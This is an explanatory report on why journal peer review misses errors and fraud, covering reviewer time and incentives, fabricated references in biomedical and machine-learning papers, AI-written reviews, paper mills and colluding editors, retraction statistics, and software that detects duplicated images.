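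## Why do reviewers miss flaws they could have seen?

The BMJ's reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in the first test paper, even though the errors were in the text they were reading. Lack of time, the rarity of serious flaws, trust in authors and weak incentives probably all contributed. These causes need different remedies, since more time does little to help a reviewer who never thinks to check whether a blot appears twice.

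### Time

Reviewers typically spend about five hours on a paper, according to a 2018 survey by Publons, a company that keeps records of researchers' reviews. In that time they read it, compare it with earlier work and write their comments.

Checking the evidence behind a paper can take longer than that. The American Journal of Political Science has had outside staff rerun authors' analyses before publication, which took about eight hours per manuscript, according to a 2017 report by William Jacoby, then the journal's editor, and his colleagues. The staff start with the authors' code and a finished dataset, so they can confirm that the data produce the printed numbers, but not that anyone collected the data. Going back to original files is also slow, and at Molecular and Cellular Biology it took six hours per affected paper for the figures alone.

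Patent offices provide some evidence that people check less well when they have less time. When US patent examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) found that they then search less and grant more patents, and that these patents are less valid on average (cited in Naito, 2026, *Flow-by-Flow*). But peer reviewers have no fixed hours per paper, and some of the flaws they miss take only seconds to read, such as a sentence describing a biased randomisation procedure.

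### Rare flaws

People are worse at finding things they seldom encounter. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, much like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After many pictures without a tool, they stopped searching each picture sooner.

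Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer to a clinic's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. But some misses in laboratory studies are hasty keystrokes. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found far fewer misses when people could change their answers.

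It is unclear whether rarity has the same effect on peer reviewers. They read one paper for hours instead of judging hundreds of pictures in a row, and they have plenty of time to correct themselves. No experiment seems to have varied the share of flawed manuscripts and measured how many flaws reviewers then find. The planted-error trials can't show the effect of rarity, because they put eight or more errors in every paper. If rarity does matter, reviewers' ordinary detection rate is lower than those trials suggest. Bik found duplicated images in about one paper in 26, so someone who reviews a few papers a year could go several years without receiving such a paper.

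Naito applies the finding to AI, arguing that as a system becomes more accurate, its errors become rarer and human checkers miss a larger share of them. This is plausible, but the total number of missed errors can still fall. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, a checker who sees 1,000 items misses 16 flawed ones if 10% are flawed, but only 3 if 1% are. The gain disappears if the number of items grows enough, since a checker who sees 10,000 items, 1% of them flawed, misses 30.

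### Trust and incentives

Journals mostly ask reviewers to judge a paper's argument. PLoS One, for example, asks whether the manuscript is technically sound and whether the data support the conclusions, and both questions presuppose that the data exist. The journal also asks whether the authors have made their data available, but a reviewer can answer that without opening the data.

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study of references in computer science papers, describes how reviewers presume good faith, trusting that authors have read the works they cite and cited them accurately. This trust is practical, because most authors are honest and a reviewer who began by doubting every measurement would never get to the argument. But it also means that reviewers may not look for a flaw they could easily see. That would explain why reviewers at the Journal of Clinical Investigation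 and its sister journal so rarely mentioned the image problems that later got manuscripts rejected.

Incentives do little to counter this habit. Unpaid and anonymous reviewers gain little from an extra day of checking and lose little if they miss something. Some conferences do penalise reviewers for lateness, and Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) note in *HalluCitation Matters* that those who miss a deadline may have their own submissions rejected. They argue that such pressure has shifted the focus from careful evaluation to finishing on time.

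Accusing an author of fraud is also risky. The reviewer usually has only the printed figure as evidence, and in a small field the author may guess who wrote the report. Because sound papers far outnumber flawed ones, a reviewer who voiced every suspicion could accuse more honest authors than dishonest ones. It is hard to know how often the risk keeps reviewers quiet, because unvoiced suspicions leave no record.

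### Invented references as a test case

Language models sometimes produce references to papers that don't exist, combining real researchers' names with a plausible title and journal. A reviewer can usually check a reference in about a minute by searching for the title. This takes no special expertise or access to the authors' files, and a reviewer can write "I could not find reference 23" without accusing anyone of fraud. Invented references are therefore a fairly clean test of whether reviewers look.

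*Fabricated citations*, a 2026 letter to The Lancet from a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, reports the largest count of fabricated references. The team used software to check about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The software looked up the identifier attached to each reference and compared that record with what the paper claimed to cite. When the two didn't match, it filtered out likely false alarms, searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted the reference as fabricated only if none of them contained it. Of the 97.1 million references the team could verify, 4,046 were fabricated, in 2,810 papers.

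The team reported the trend in two different units:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The librarian Aaron Tay points out that the widely quoted twelvefold rise is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. The two measures differ because some papers contain several invented references. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fakes attributed to real urologists.

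The audit probably missed some cases. It left out references without a PubMed identifier, and the team estimated how often the software's findings were right (91%) but not how many fabricated references it overlooked, according to Practical Neurology. The team also could not tell how much of the rise was due to AI writing tools and how much to paper mills or other misconduct. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where a team member works.

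Machine-learning conferences have published invented references too, though many researchers in the field study the models that cause the problem and should be better placed to spot it. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed a scan of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's largest conferences. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools, ran the scan and found 100 invented references in 53 papers, each read by three to five reviewers. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, used their own software on papers from NeurIPS, the USENIX Security conference and two other venues. Sakai and colleagues examined three language-processing conferences, including EMNLP, and Xu and colleagues eight venues in AI and computer security.

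| Study | Papers published in 2025 | What the study counted | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | 4,841 at NeurIPS | At least one invented reference | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security | At least two references that were probably invented or had largely wrong author lists | About 5% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 4,167 at EMNLP and its workshops | At least one invented reference | 3.7% |
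| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security venues | At least one invalid reference | 1.6% |

The first two studies disagree widely about NeurIPS, even though Russinovich and colleagues required two bad references per paper and GPTZero only one. Russinovich and colleagues' broader definition may explain part of the gap, and software errors could explain more. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) withdrew an earlier estimate that 17% of citations in a set of AI survey papers could not be resolved, because errors in extracting text from PDFs had made real references look invented. Sakai and colleagues checked by hand the 2,950 papers their software had flagged and confirmed an invented reference in only 295.

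The growth is easier to trust than the exact level because Sakai and colleagues used the same method for both years. They found 20 affected papers in 2024 (0.28%) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%). Invalid references also have sources other than AI. Xu and colleagues found them in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024, a period that began before ChatGPT existed. One invalid reference appeared in 16 papers, probably because authors copied it from each other.

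Like Bik's survey, these counts don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many invented references reviewers caught. Authors also submit a final version after acceptance, so some reviewers may never have seen the bad references. But Ansari cites a separate GPTZero scan that found more than 50 invented references in papers still under review for ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference. Reviewers had given some of the papers containing them 8 out of 10. One reference in the accepted version of a NeurIPS paper listed its author as "Firstname Lastname", which a reader could have noticed without looking anything up.

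In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references. Among authors, 41.5% admitted copying reference entries without checking them.

Skipping this check makes sense for an individual reviewer. A typical paper has about 40 references, so looking them all up at a minute each takes 40 minutes. In early 2026, one biomedical paper in 277 was affected, so a reviewer would spend about 185 hours for each affected paper found. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of an automated scan at about four cents a paper, or roughly $11 for 277 papers, plus some human time to confirm what the software flags. For this flaw, journals could get much better results by running a program than by asking reviewers to try harder. Passing the check would still be little evidence of a paper's quality. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific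 Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, describes an absence of fake citations as a necessary but insufficient sign that a paper is what it claims to be.

### More submissions, and reviews written by AI

Reviewers may soon have even less time for each paper as submissions rise. Elsevier received more than 4.2 million submissions in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024, and Springer Nature's grew by over 30% to 3.1 million, according to figures collected in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026). For much of the twentieth century, the number of scientific publications grew by only about 4% to 6% a year. Some of the fastest growth in submissions has been at small journals, which may be least able to screen out weak work. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) reports that submissions rose by 81% in early 2026 at journals that had been receiving fewer than 15 a quarter, compared with 20% at journals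 receiving more than 1,500.

Editors also have to ask more people to get each review. Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), which summarises data from ScholarOne, a submission system used by many journals. The number of reviews stayed about the same because invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period. The pool of reviewers grew by 54%, so the average reviewer probably did fewer reviews. Silverchair, which runs ScholarOne, attributes part of the fall in the acceptance rate to editors inviting the wrong people.

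A flat supply of reviews is still a problem when submissions are growing. If reviewers' total time stayed the same while submissions grew by 20% a year, the time available per submission would halve in under four years. Editors can offset this by rejecting more papers without review, and Silverchair reports that they are doing so. If they can't keep up, the result may be what Hullman calls a "review death spiral", in which overloaded reviewers judge papers less reliably and authors respond by submitting more low-quality papers, which adds to the overload.

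Some reviewers now save time by using AI. Pangram Labs, a company that makes detectors for AI-written text, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated, as *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) notes. That figure depends heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on the reviews of about 600 ICLR papers:

| Detector | Fully AI-generated | Human-written, refined with AI | Human-written |
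|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

The comparison can't settle which detector is right, because nobody knows which reviews were really AI-generated. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) offers some support for Pangram's results. Authors at ICLR had complained that 58 reviews were AI-generated, and Pangram had independently labelled 50 of them that way. But authors presumably complained about the most obvious cases, so this is weak evidence of Pangram's accuracy on the other reviews. Both detectors suggest that AI played some part in more than half of the reviews. Whether such reviews catch fewer errors than human ones depends on how accurate AI reviewers are.

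### When impressive papers become cheap to produce

Achim, of the University of York, argues that AI could weaken peer review even if the number of researchers stayed the same. In his mathematical model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only a paper's scope, roughly how ambitious and extensive it is. The editor decides in advance how deeply reviewers should examine papers of each scope. Deeper review establishes more of a paper's claims as reliable knowledge, which authors value, but it takes more of reviewers' limited time.

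Scope helps the editor tell strong work from weak as long as it is expensive to produce. Suppose that strong researchers submit papers of scope x_H and weak ones submit papers of smaller scope x_L, and that each scope brings its own depth of review. Let v_H and v_L be the value that a weak researcher would get from each of these packages, and let c be the cost to that researcher of producing a given scope. The weak researcher has no reason to imitate the strong one if

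v_H − v_L ≤ c(x_H) − c(x_L).

A weak researcher will produce a larger paper only if the gain from passing as a strong researcher exceeds the extra effort required. If the gain is 3 and the extra effort is 5, the weak researcher sticks to the smaller paper. If AI cuts the extra effort to 1, the weak researcher produces the larger one.

The editor can respond by demanding even greater scope from strong researchers, which gives reviewers more to examine. Or the editor can make imitation less rewarding by giving strong papers less scrutiny than they deserve and weak papers more. Both responses make reviewers' time less productive. Achim proves that once technology passes some level, making papers even easier to produce never increases the knowledge that a fixed amount of reviewer time can verify, and may reduce it, even if the editor always chooses the best available rule.

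Reviewers then make the loss larger. In the model, they are volunteers who give more time when they expect an hour of reviewing to contribute more to science. As that contribution falls, they give less time, and the journal verifies even less. If a 1% cut in reviewer time reduces verified knowledge by 0.5%, and the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the time given, this withdrawal makes the original loss about a third larger. The decline can level off if the editor stops distinguishing between strong and weak researchers. Under further assumptions about how review works, it continues indefinitely.

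The result reverses if the editor can observe quality directly. Nobody can then gain by imitation, so making papers easier to produce never reduces verified knowledge or reviewers' time and may increase both. In this model, easier production does harm only because the editor can't tell which papers are good.

Some evidence suggests that this is already getting harder. Achim cites Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), who found that manuscripts with more sophisticated writing were more likely to be published if written without AI, but less likely if written with its help. Achim's model is theoretical, and Achim does not estimate where the threshold lies or whether science has reached it. The model also leaves out fraud, since its weak researchers do poorer work but don't invent data. Fabricators have long been able to imitate ambitious research by claiming large experiments without paying to run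 them.

The most doubtful assumption is that AI makes papers easier to write but not easier to review. That is already false for references, which software can check for a few cents a paper, although this does not show whether anyone ran the experiment. Achim shows that better checking tools would increase both verified knowledge and the time reviewers offer, as would reliable early information about a paper's quality. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether checking gets easier as fast as writing does.

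## What do paper mills and retractions show about fraud produced in bulk?

The reviewers described so far were mostly honest and read one paper at a time. A paper mill evades them by spreading its fabrications over many papers, so that no single reviewer can see what the papers have in common. Sometimes an editor or reviewer who is supposed to check the papers also helps the mill.

### How a paper mill works

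Paper mills earn money by selling papers quickly and in large numbers, so they reuse whatever they can. According to Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, mills probably start from templates, changing only details such as the gene or the type of cancer. They add invented data and figures that they have altered or used before. Some of the papers also contain technical mistakes, such as naming the wrong reagents.

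Paper mill customers pay to be listed as authors, often alongside people they have never worked with. One Russian mill sold papers to more than 800 researchers at over 300 universities in at least 39 countries. The price can depend on the journal's impact factor. Demand seems to be high where careers depend on publishing. In a survey of medical residents in southwest China, 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting someone else write their papers, or writing papers for others (cited in Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025, *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*).

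A mill may send the same manuscript to several journals at once. This makes ordinary reviewing much less effective. If each journal independently rejected 80% of a mill's manuscripts, a manuscript sent to five journals would still have a 67% chance of getting into at least one. Mills also seem to favour journals that have accepted their work before.

Some brokers place papers in journals for a fee. Richardson and colleagues used archived web pages to follow one of them, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), which lists journals in which it can guarantee publication. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus, a database that many institutions use to decide which publications count, later removed 13 of the 39 Scopus-indexed journals that ARDA had listed in 2020, compared with only 0.5% of all the indexed journals active that year. ARDA adapted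 quickly. In May 2021 it dropped a group of journals that Scopus had removed and added new ones in their place.

Some articles in the journals ARDA listed were clearly off-topic. For example, a journal about HIV/AIDS care published one on roasting hazelnuts. In the five journals that Richardson and colleagues examined closely, between 34% and 98.7% of each journal's articles were outside its stated subject. An expert reviewer is unlikely to have missed this, so more likely nobody did any real reviewing.

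### When the editor is part of the scheme

PLoS One names the editor who handled each article, so Richardson and colleagues could look for editors with unusual records. The journal had published 276,956 articles since 2006 and retracted 702 of them, or about one in 395. An editor who had accepted 100 papers would therefore usually have no retractions. The researchers calculated how many retractions each of 18,329 editors would have had by chance, given the years they worked, and flagged those with significantly more. They did the same for articles with comments on PubPeer, where most comments report possible problems.

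The 45 editors identified as suspicious, 0.25% of the total, had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. That implies a retraction rate of roughly 6% for the articles they accepted, compared with less than 0.2% for those accepted by other editors.

Some of this concentration follows from the method, since the researchers selected editors partly for having many retractions. A journal that finds one bad paper may also review the same editor's other decisions, which would raise that editor's count. But other evidence suggests collusion. PLoS One had retracted papers written by 25 of the 45 editors. One group of editors, active from 2020 to 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another, and the journal has retracted more than half of the articles that this group accepted. The nearly identical retraction notices cite concerns about authorship, competing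 interests and peer review.

Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLoS One's publisher, said in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub with a spoon’* (2025) that the journal may look worse than others because it publishes the data needed for this analysis. She also said that the publisher now screens new papers, authors and editors more thoroughly. Richardson and colleagues found similar patterns at ten journals published by Hindawi, where they flagged 53 editors for accepting too many papers that the journals later retracted.

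An honest editor can also receive a fake review, for instance from an email address that the author controls. Fake peer review is the largest category of retractions in RetractBASE's *2025 insights*, a summary of an open database of retracted and withdrawn publications. It accounts for 16.6% of the records, compared with 10.9% for manipulated data or images.

In all these cases the reviewing is captured, meaning that someone with an interest in publishing the paper controls the check. Failures of captured reviewing don't show whether a competent expert could have spotted the fraud. Suppose that a third of mill papers go to editors who accept them regardless of quality, and honest reviewers stop half of the rest. Review as a whole then stops only 33% of mill papers. Someone who saw only that figure would underestimate the honest reviewers' skill, and training those reviewers would do nothing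 about the captured third.

But capture can't explain most of the failures described earlier. The BMJ itself chose the reviewers for its planted-error trials, and they still missed most of the major errors. Even at PLoS One, about 70% of the retracted articles went through editors whom Richardson and colleagues did not flag.

### Fraud that shows only when papers are compared

A mill could have passed Bik's check by using each image only once per paper. To find images shared between papers, Richardson and colleagues collected reports from PubPeer and drew a network in which a link joins two papers with the same image. After they left out groups of fewer than 30 papers, the network had 2,213 papers and 4,188 links in 20 separate groups, the largest with 622 papers.

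They then divided these groups into smaller clusters of closely linked papers. In nearly every cluster, the papers had appeared within a short period and with only a few publishers. We would expect this pattern if a mill kept a stock of images, used it for a batch of papers, and placed the batch with publishers where it had help. Some of the clustering could instead come from how PubPeer's volunteers search, since someone who finds a duplicate may look next at other papers from the same journal and year.

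In one recent case, a single reviewer could have done little. The Journal of Cellular Biochemistry retracted a 2019 study of erectile dysfunction in diabetic rats because its images also appeared in articles by other groups. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Electrophoresis porn’* (2026), they turned up in 23 unrelated papers. A reviewer who read only the rat study would have seen ordinary western blots, and would have noticed the problem only by remembering the same bands from a paper on another subject. If the rat study was among the first of these papers to appear, the reviewer may have had little to compare it with, so journals need to check for reused images again after publication.

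Comparing 2,213 papers with each other takes about 2.4 million comparisons, even before counting the separate panels in each paper. Nobody could do this by reading, so it requires image-matching software. Publishers would also have to share information about submissions to catch a manuscript sent to several of them at once.

Comparison can reveal suspicious patterns in whole fields too. Richardson and colleagues compared several closely related areas of RNA biology. In each, journals corrected about 1.5% to 2.5% of papers, which suggests that readers were checking these areas about equally. But the retraction rate was about 0.1% for work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 and peaked at about 4% for long non-coding RNAs, a topic that mills are thought to favour. Honest mistakes are a poor explanation for this gap, though it may be somewhat exaggerated because people who hunt for mill papers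 concentrate on the topics they already suspect.

This kind of comparison detects reuse rather than fabrication, so it misses a researcher who invents a new blot for a single paper. It works on paper mills because they save money by reusing material, and it might work on AI agents that share a model and therefore repeat the same errors.

### How much mill fraud is there?

Richardson and colleagues compiled 32,786 suspected mill papers from several expert lists and estimated how fast the number published each year was growing. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year, which gives the annual rates in the last column.

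| Papers published per year | Doubling time | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| All scientific articles | 15 years | 5% |
| Articles with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 21% |
| Articles later retracted | 3.3 years | 23% |
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 59% |

At these rates, ten years would multiply suspected mill papers by about 100 and the whole literature by only 1.6. The trend for mill papers is the least certain of the four, because it depends on how hard people have looked for them. If volunteers search recent papers more thoroughly than older ones, the list will show rapid growth even if fraud is stable. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that there may always have been a large amount of organised fraud.

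Most suspected papers stay in the literature. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected papers that the researchers could match to a bibliographic database (8,589 of 29,956). They had retracted 34.1% of the papers in the image-sharing network, even though two unrelated experiments can't produce the same photograph. Extrapolating from current trends, the researchers estimate that only about 25% of suspected papers will ever be retracted.

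The number of mill papers that nobody has suspected is much harder to estimate. Richardson and colleagues report that experts agree the vast majority remain undetected, and Richardson told Retraction Watch that "we're only detecting a tiny, tiny fraction of the problem." These are informed opinions, not measurements. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected mill papers over the past 20 years. If that is right, the list of 32,786 contains at most about 8% of them.

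### A language model that looks for mill papers

Scancar and colleagues tried to measure the problem in cancer research directly. They trained BERT, a fairly small language model, to recognise titles and abstracts that resemble those of known mill papers. Their examples were 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database labels as mill products, and they chose 2,202 papers that were probably genuine for comparison. The model scores each sentence and decides whether to flag the paper based on the average.

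They tested it on two sets of papers that it had not seen in training:

| Test set | Mill papers flagged (sensitivity) | Comparison papers wrongly flagged (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) |
| Papers listed by image experts | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) |

The researchers then ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In 2022 it passed 10% even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor.

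The number of flags is not the number of mill papers, because the model misses some and wrongly flags others. Let F be the share of papers flagged, s the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate of mill papers. Then

F = sb + f(1 − b),

and so

b = (F − f) / (s − f).

If the error rates from the Retraction Watch test are right, about 6.7% of cancer papers came from mills and 41% of the flags are wrong. If the rates from the image experts' test are right, 10.4% came from mills and 8% of the flags are wrong. Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 30% of flags would be wrong if 10% of cancer papers came from mills.

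All these estimates assume that the model is as accurate on ordinary papers as it was in the tests, and it may well be less accurate. Because nobody knows which ordinary papers are genuine, the researchers took their comparison papers largely from four leading journals and from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and these may differ from mill papers in many ways besides honesty. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary genuine papers, it would flag about as many papers as it did even if none came from mills. Such a high error rate is unlikely for older papers, because the model flagged only a low share of those from the early 2000s, but this is weaker evidence about recent papers, whose authors and topics differ.

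Telling fraudulent papers from others can be harder when the two groups are more alike. Markowitz (2026), in *Retractions Revisited*, matched 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 others from the same journals and years, nearly all on similar topics. Several text-based models could tell the two groups apart, but the best was right only 76% of the time, compared with 91% and 93% in Scancar's tests. The gap could also have other causes, since Markowitz used different models and not all of his fraudulent papers came from mills.

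A particular worry is that BERT learned to recognise the English of Chinese authors, who wrote most of the known mill papers. It flagged 36% of cancer papers from China and 2% of those from the United States. Scancar and colleagues suggest that the model is not biased against Chinese papers, because these made up 90% of the mill papers it missed but only 47% of the test papers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of the test papers were comparison papers, few of them likely to be Chinese, so Chinese papers must have made up close to 90% of all the mill papers in the test. The model may have missed Chinese and other mill papers at similar rates. A better test would measure how often it flags genuine Chinese papers, but the study included few Chinese papers that were known to be sound.

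Independent evidence gives some support to the model's flags. Earlier researchers had found 873 cancer papers with problems such as wrong DNA sequences or misidentified cell lines. The model had no information about those errors but flagged 72% of the papers, about seven times its overall rate. However, these problems also occur in honest work, and the papers may come from the same fields and countries that the model flags most.

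A flag from the model shows only that a paper's title and abstract resemble those of retracted mill papers, not that anyone invented the data. A mill may have copied its wording from a genuine paper, or an honest researcher may have imitated a mill paper without knowing what it was. Three journals now use the model to screen submissions, and their editors never reject a paper because of a flag alone. They also don't tell authors about flags, so that mills can't learn which templates to avoid. The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. Mills may have switched to new AI-written templates that the model does not recognise, but publishers may also be screening better, or some recent papers may not be listed yet.

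### Why retractions are a poor measure of fraud

Yearly retraction totals depend heavily on when publishers finish large investigations. Journals retracted more than 10,000 articles in 2023, a record, according to *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026). RetractBASE counted 6,844 retraction notices in 2025, 18.5% fewer than in 2024. This drop does not show that fraud is falling, because Wiley, which had bought Hindawi, retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers over two years, and no later investigation has matched that.

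One journal can noticeably change a year's retraction total. RetractBASE lists 612 notices at Heliyon in 2025, up from 24 the year before. Bioengineered retracted 119 papers in October 2026 alone (Retraction Watch, *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues*, 2026). Ceramics International had withdrawn 56 by August, more than 50 of them at the request of one independent expert (Retraction Watch, *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns*, 2026). Richardson and colleagues found that most retractions in 2023 came in batches of more than ten.

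Retractions also come late. Venturini and colleagues put the typical delay at about two years after publication. Among 20,784 papers that had PubPeer comments before they were retracted, the median time from first comment to retraction was 10 months, according to PubPeer figures in Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026). Both figures understate how slowly journals act, because they leave out papers that journals should have retracted but never did.

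Retraction rates do not show where fraud is most common. Two or three publishers account for half of all retracted papers from 2021, but they may have published more fraud or investigated it more thoroughly. Journals had retracted about 0.12% of all papers published that year. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate that mill papers make up about 3% of the literature in biology and medicine, which is 25 times as much. The two figures cover different fields, but they suggest that most mill papers are not retracted.

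Journals retract papers for many reasons besides invented data. In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), the publisher MDPI attributed 43% of 2025 retractions to paper mills or compromised peer review, 23% to problems with citations, and 15% to manipulated images or data. A paper can have several of these faults, so the shares depend on which one whoever classifies it considers most serious.

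Markowitz used language models to classify 16,663 retraction notices and found that 1,540 of them, about 9%, described fraud. He counted as fraud any invented, falsified or manipulated data and images, and formal findings of misconduct. He excluded plagiarism and authorship disputes. This helps explain why his figure is much lower than those of earlier studies, which attributed most biomedical retractions to misconduct.

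The first two models agreed on the labels for all but 297 notices, and a third model settled the rest. But the labels reflect only what the journals wrote, and publishers often keep notices vague because they fear legal action, so the true share of retractions involving invented data is probably higher than 9%. A journal that retracts a mill paper for compromised peer review may never find out whether the experiment took place.

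## What can forensic tools catch, and do they work on generated figures?

Reviewers missed most of the duplicated figures described so far because nobody compared the right two images. Software can make that comparison for every paper a journal receives. This is a form of forensic screening, which looks for physical or statistical traces of fabrication instead of judging the scientific argument. Other forensic tools check whether reported numbers are arithmetically possible, or try to recognise AI-generated images.

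### How software finds a reused image

To find every repeat in a paper with 40 image panels, a reader has to compare 780 pairs. Imagetwin and Proofig, commercial tools that several publishers use, do this automatically. Their exact methods are proprietary, but published academic systems show the general approach.

The software first extracts the figures from the PDF and splits them into panels. In each panel it finds many small, distinctive spots, such as the edge of a cell or a speck on a membrane, and describes the pattern of light and dark around each spot as a list of numbers. It measures the pattern relative to the spot's size and direction, so the numbers stay nearly the same if someone enlarges or rotates the image. Cropping removes some spots but doesn't change the rest. Detecting a mirror image takes an extra step, such as comparing a flipped copy.

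Next, the software looks for spots in different panels whose numbers match. One match is weak evidence, because two unrelated blots can contain similar specks. Several matches that all fit the same movement, such as a quarter turn and a shift to the left, are much less likely to be chance. *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* describes an earlier tool by Acuna and colleagues that discards any pair of images with three or fewer matching points. Once the software works out the movement, it can line up the two images and mark the whole area they share.

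The commercial tools also search for matches in other papers. Imagetwin's database held about 75 million scientific images in late 2024, and Proofig advertises a search of more than 155 million. An academic system called *SILA* also draws a graph of how one image may have been made from another, even across publications.

A person then decides whether each match is a problem. At the microbiology society ASM, an image specialist inspects whatever Imagetwin flags, then overlays the two images in Photoshop and subtracts one from the other, which turns identical areas completely black. During the pilot that Chaturvedi and colleagues describe, staff reported a concern only if the software scan, the inspection and the subtraction all supported it. They still had to ask the authors for an explanation, since a control image may legitimately appear twice if the caption discloses the reuse.

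### Software against human screeners

The most direct comparison of searching by eye and with software is David's *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* (2023). David searched the journal's 715 papers with photographs, blots or similar images by eye, then again with Imagetwin. Together, the two searches found inappropriate duplications in 115 papers (16%). Months of careful searching by eye had found 74 of these (64%) and missed 41.

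The software also picked up nearly all of the images that David had already marked, and worked up to three times faster, according to The Publication Plan's *Image duplication in scientific papers* (2024). That overlap is the best evidence here of the software's sensitivity, because David made the first list without its help. But it may overstate that sensitivity, because duplications that a person can see are probably easier for software too, and the list leaves out any that both searches missed. David alone judged the results of both searches, which reviewers of the preprint criticised as a possible source of bias.

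People with less practice do much worse than David. *How good are medical students and researchers in detecting duplications* (Mijatović, Žuljević and colleagues, 2025) tested students and researchers with a pen-and-paper survey. The 831 students found a median of 29.4% of the duplications and the 26 researchers found 32.4%, according to a summary in Proofig's *Transforming Submission and Review Processes*. Proofig has an interest in such a result, but the study was independent. It suggests that telling reviewers to look for duplicated images would have limited benefit for journals.

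The five editors at the cancer journals who found more duplications with Proofig than by eye also worked faster with it. Evanko reports an average of 4.4 minutes per manuscript with the tool and 8 minutes without it. But the editors always searched by eye first, so they already knew the figures when they used Proofig. This probably exaggerates both the time saved and the number of extra duplications found.

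False alarms seem manageable if a person filters the flags. Evanko's editors sent authors 207 queries about possible duplications, and only 12 (6%) turned out not to be duplications at all. But the editors had already thrown out flags they thought were wrong, and the study does not count those. Proofig calls its false-positive rates "very low" without giving a number.

Even after software correctly flags a figure, resolving the problem takes work and requires original data or a new experiment. Chaturvedi and colleagues report an average of about 14 emails per duplication, and as many as 42 where authors had to repeat experiments or the journal changed its decision. Resolving a figure problem took an average of 1.5 hours of staff time before publication and up to 10 hours afterwards. In 12 difficult cases, staff consulted the journals' editors, who asked for new experiments in three and accepted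 data from replicate experiments in three. The other six were the manuscripts whose acceptance the journals revoked.

### What a search across papers adds

*High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) began as a review of treatments for early brain injury after a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. Hundreds of compounds had apparently worked in animals, although no effective treatment exists for patients. That seemed implausible, so the team checked the studies' images instead.

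They inspected 608 articles themselves and with Imagetwin, and judged 243 (40%) problematic, nearly all because of images. Few of these had drawn earlier complaints. In 133 articles, an image overlapped with one in a different article. By contrast, only about 5% of the duplications in the ASM pilot involved an earlier article.

The two results differ partly because Imagetwin's database was smaller during the ASM pilot, and probably also because the authors differed. ASM's staff mostly found mistakes in assembling figures, such as a placeholder image that someone forgot to replace. Aquarius and colleagues thought it unlikely that so many problems, across many institutions, were all honest mistakes. Searching a database therefore matters most in fields where paper mills are active, while comparing images within each paper may catch most of the image problems in an ordinary journal's submissions.

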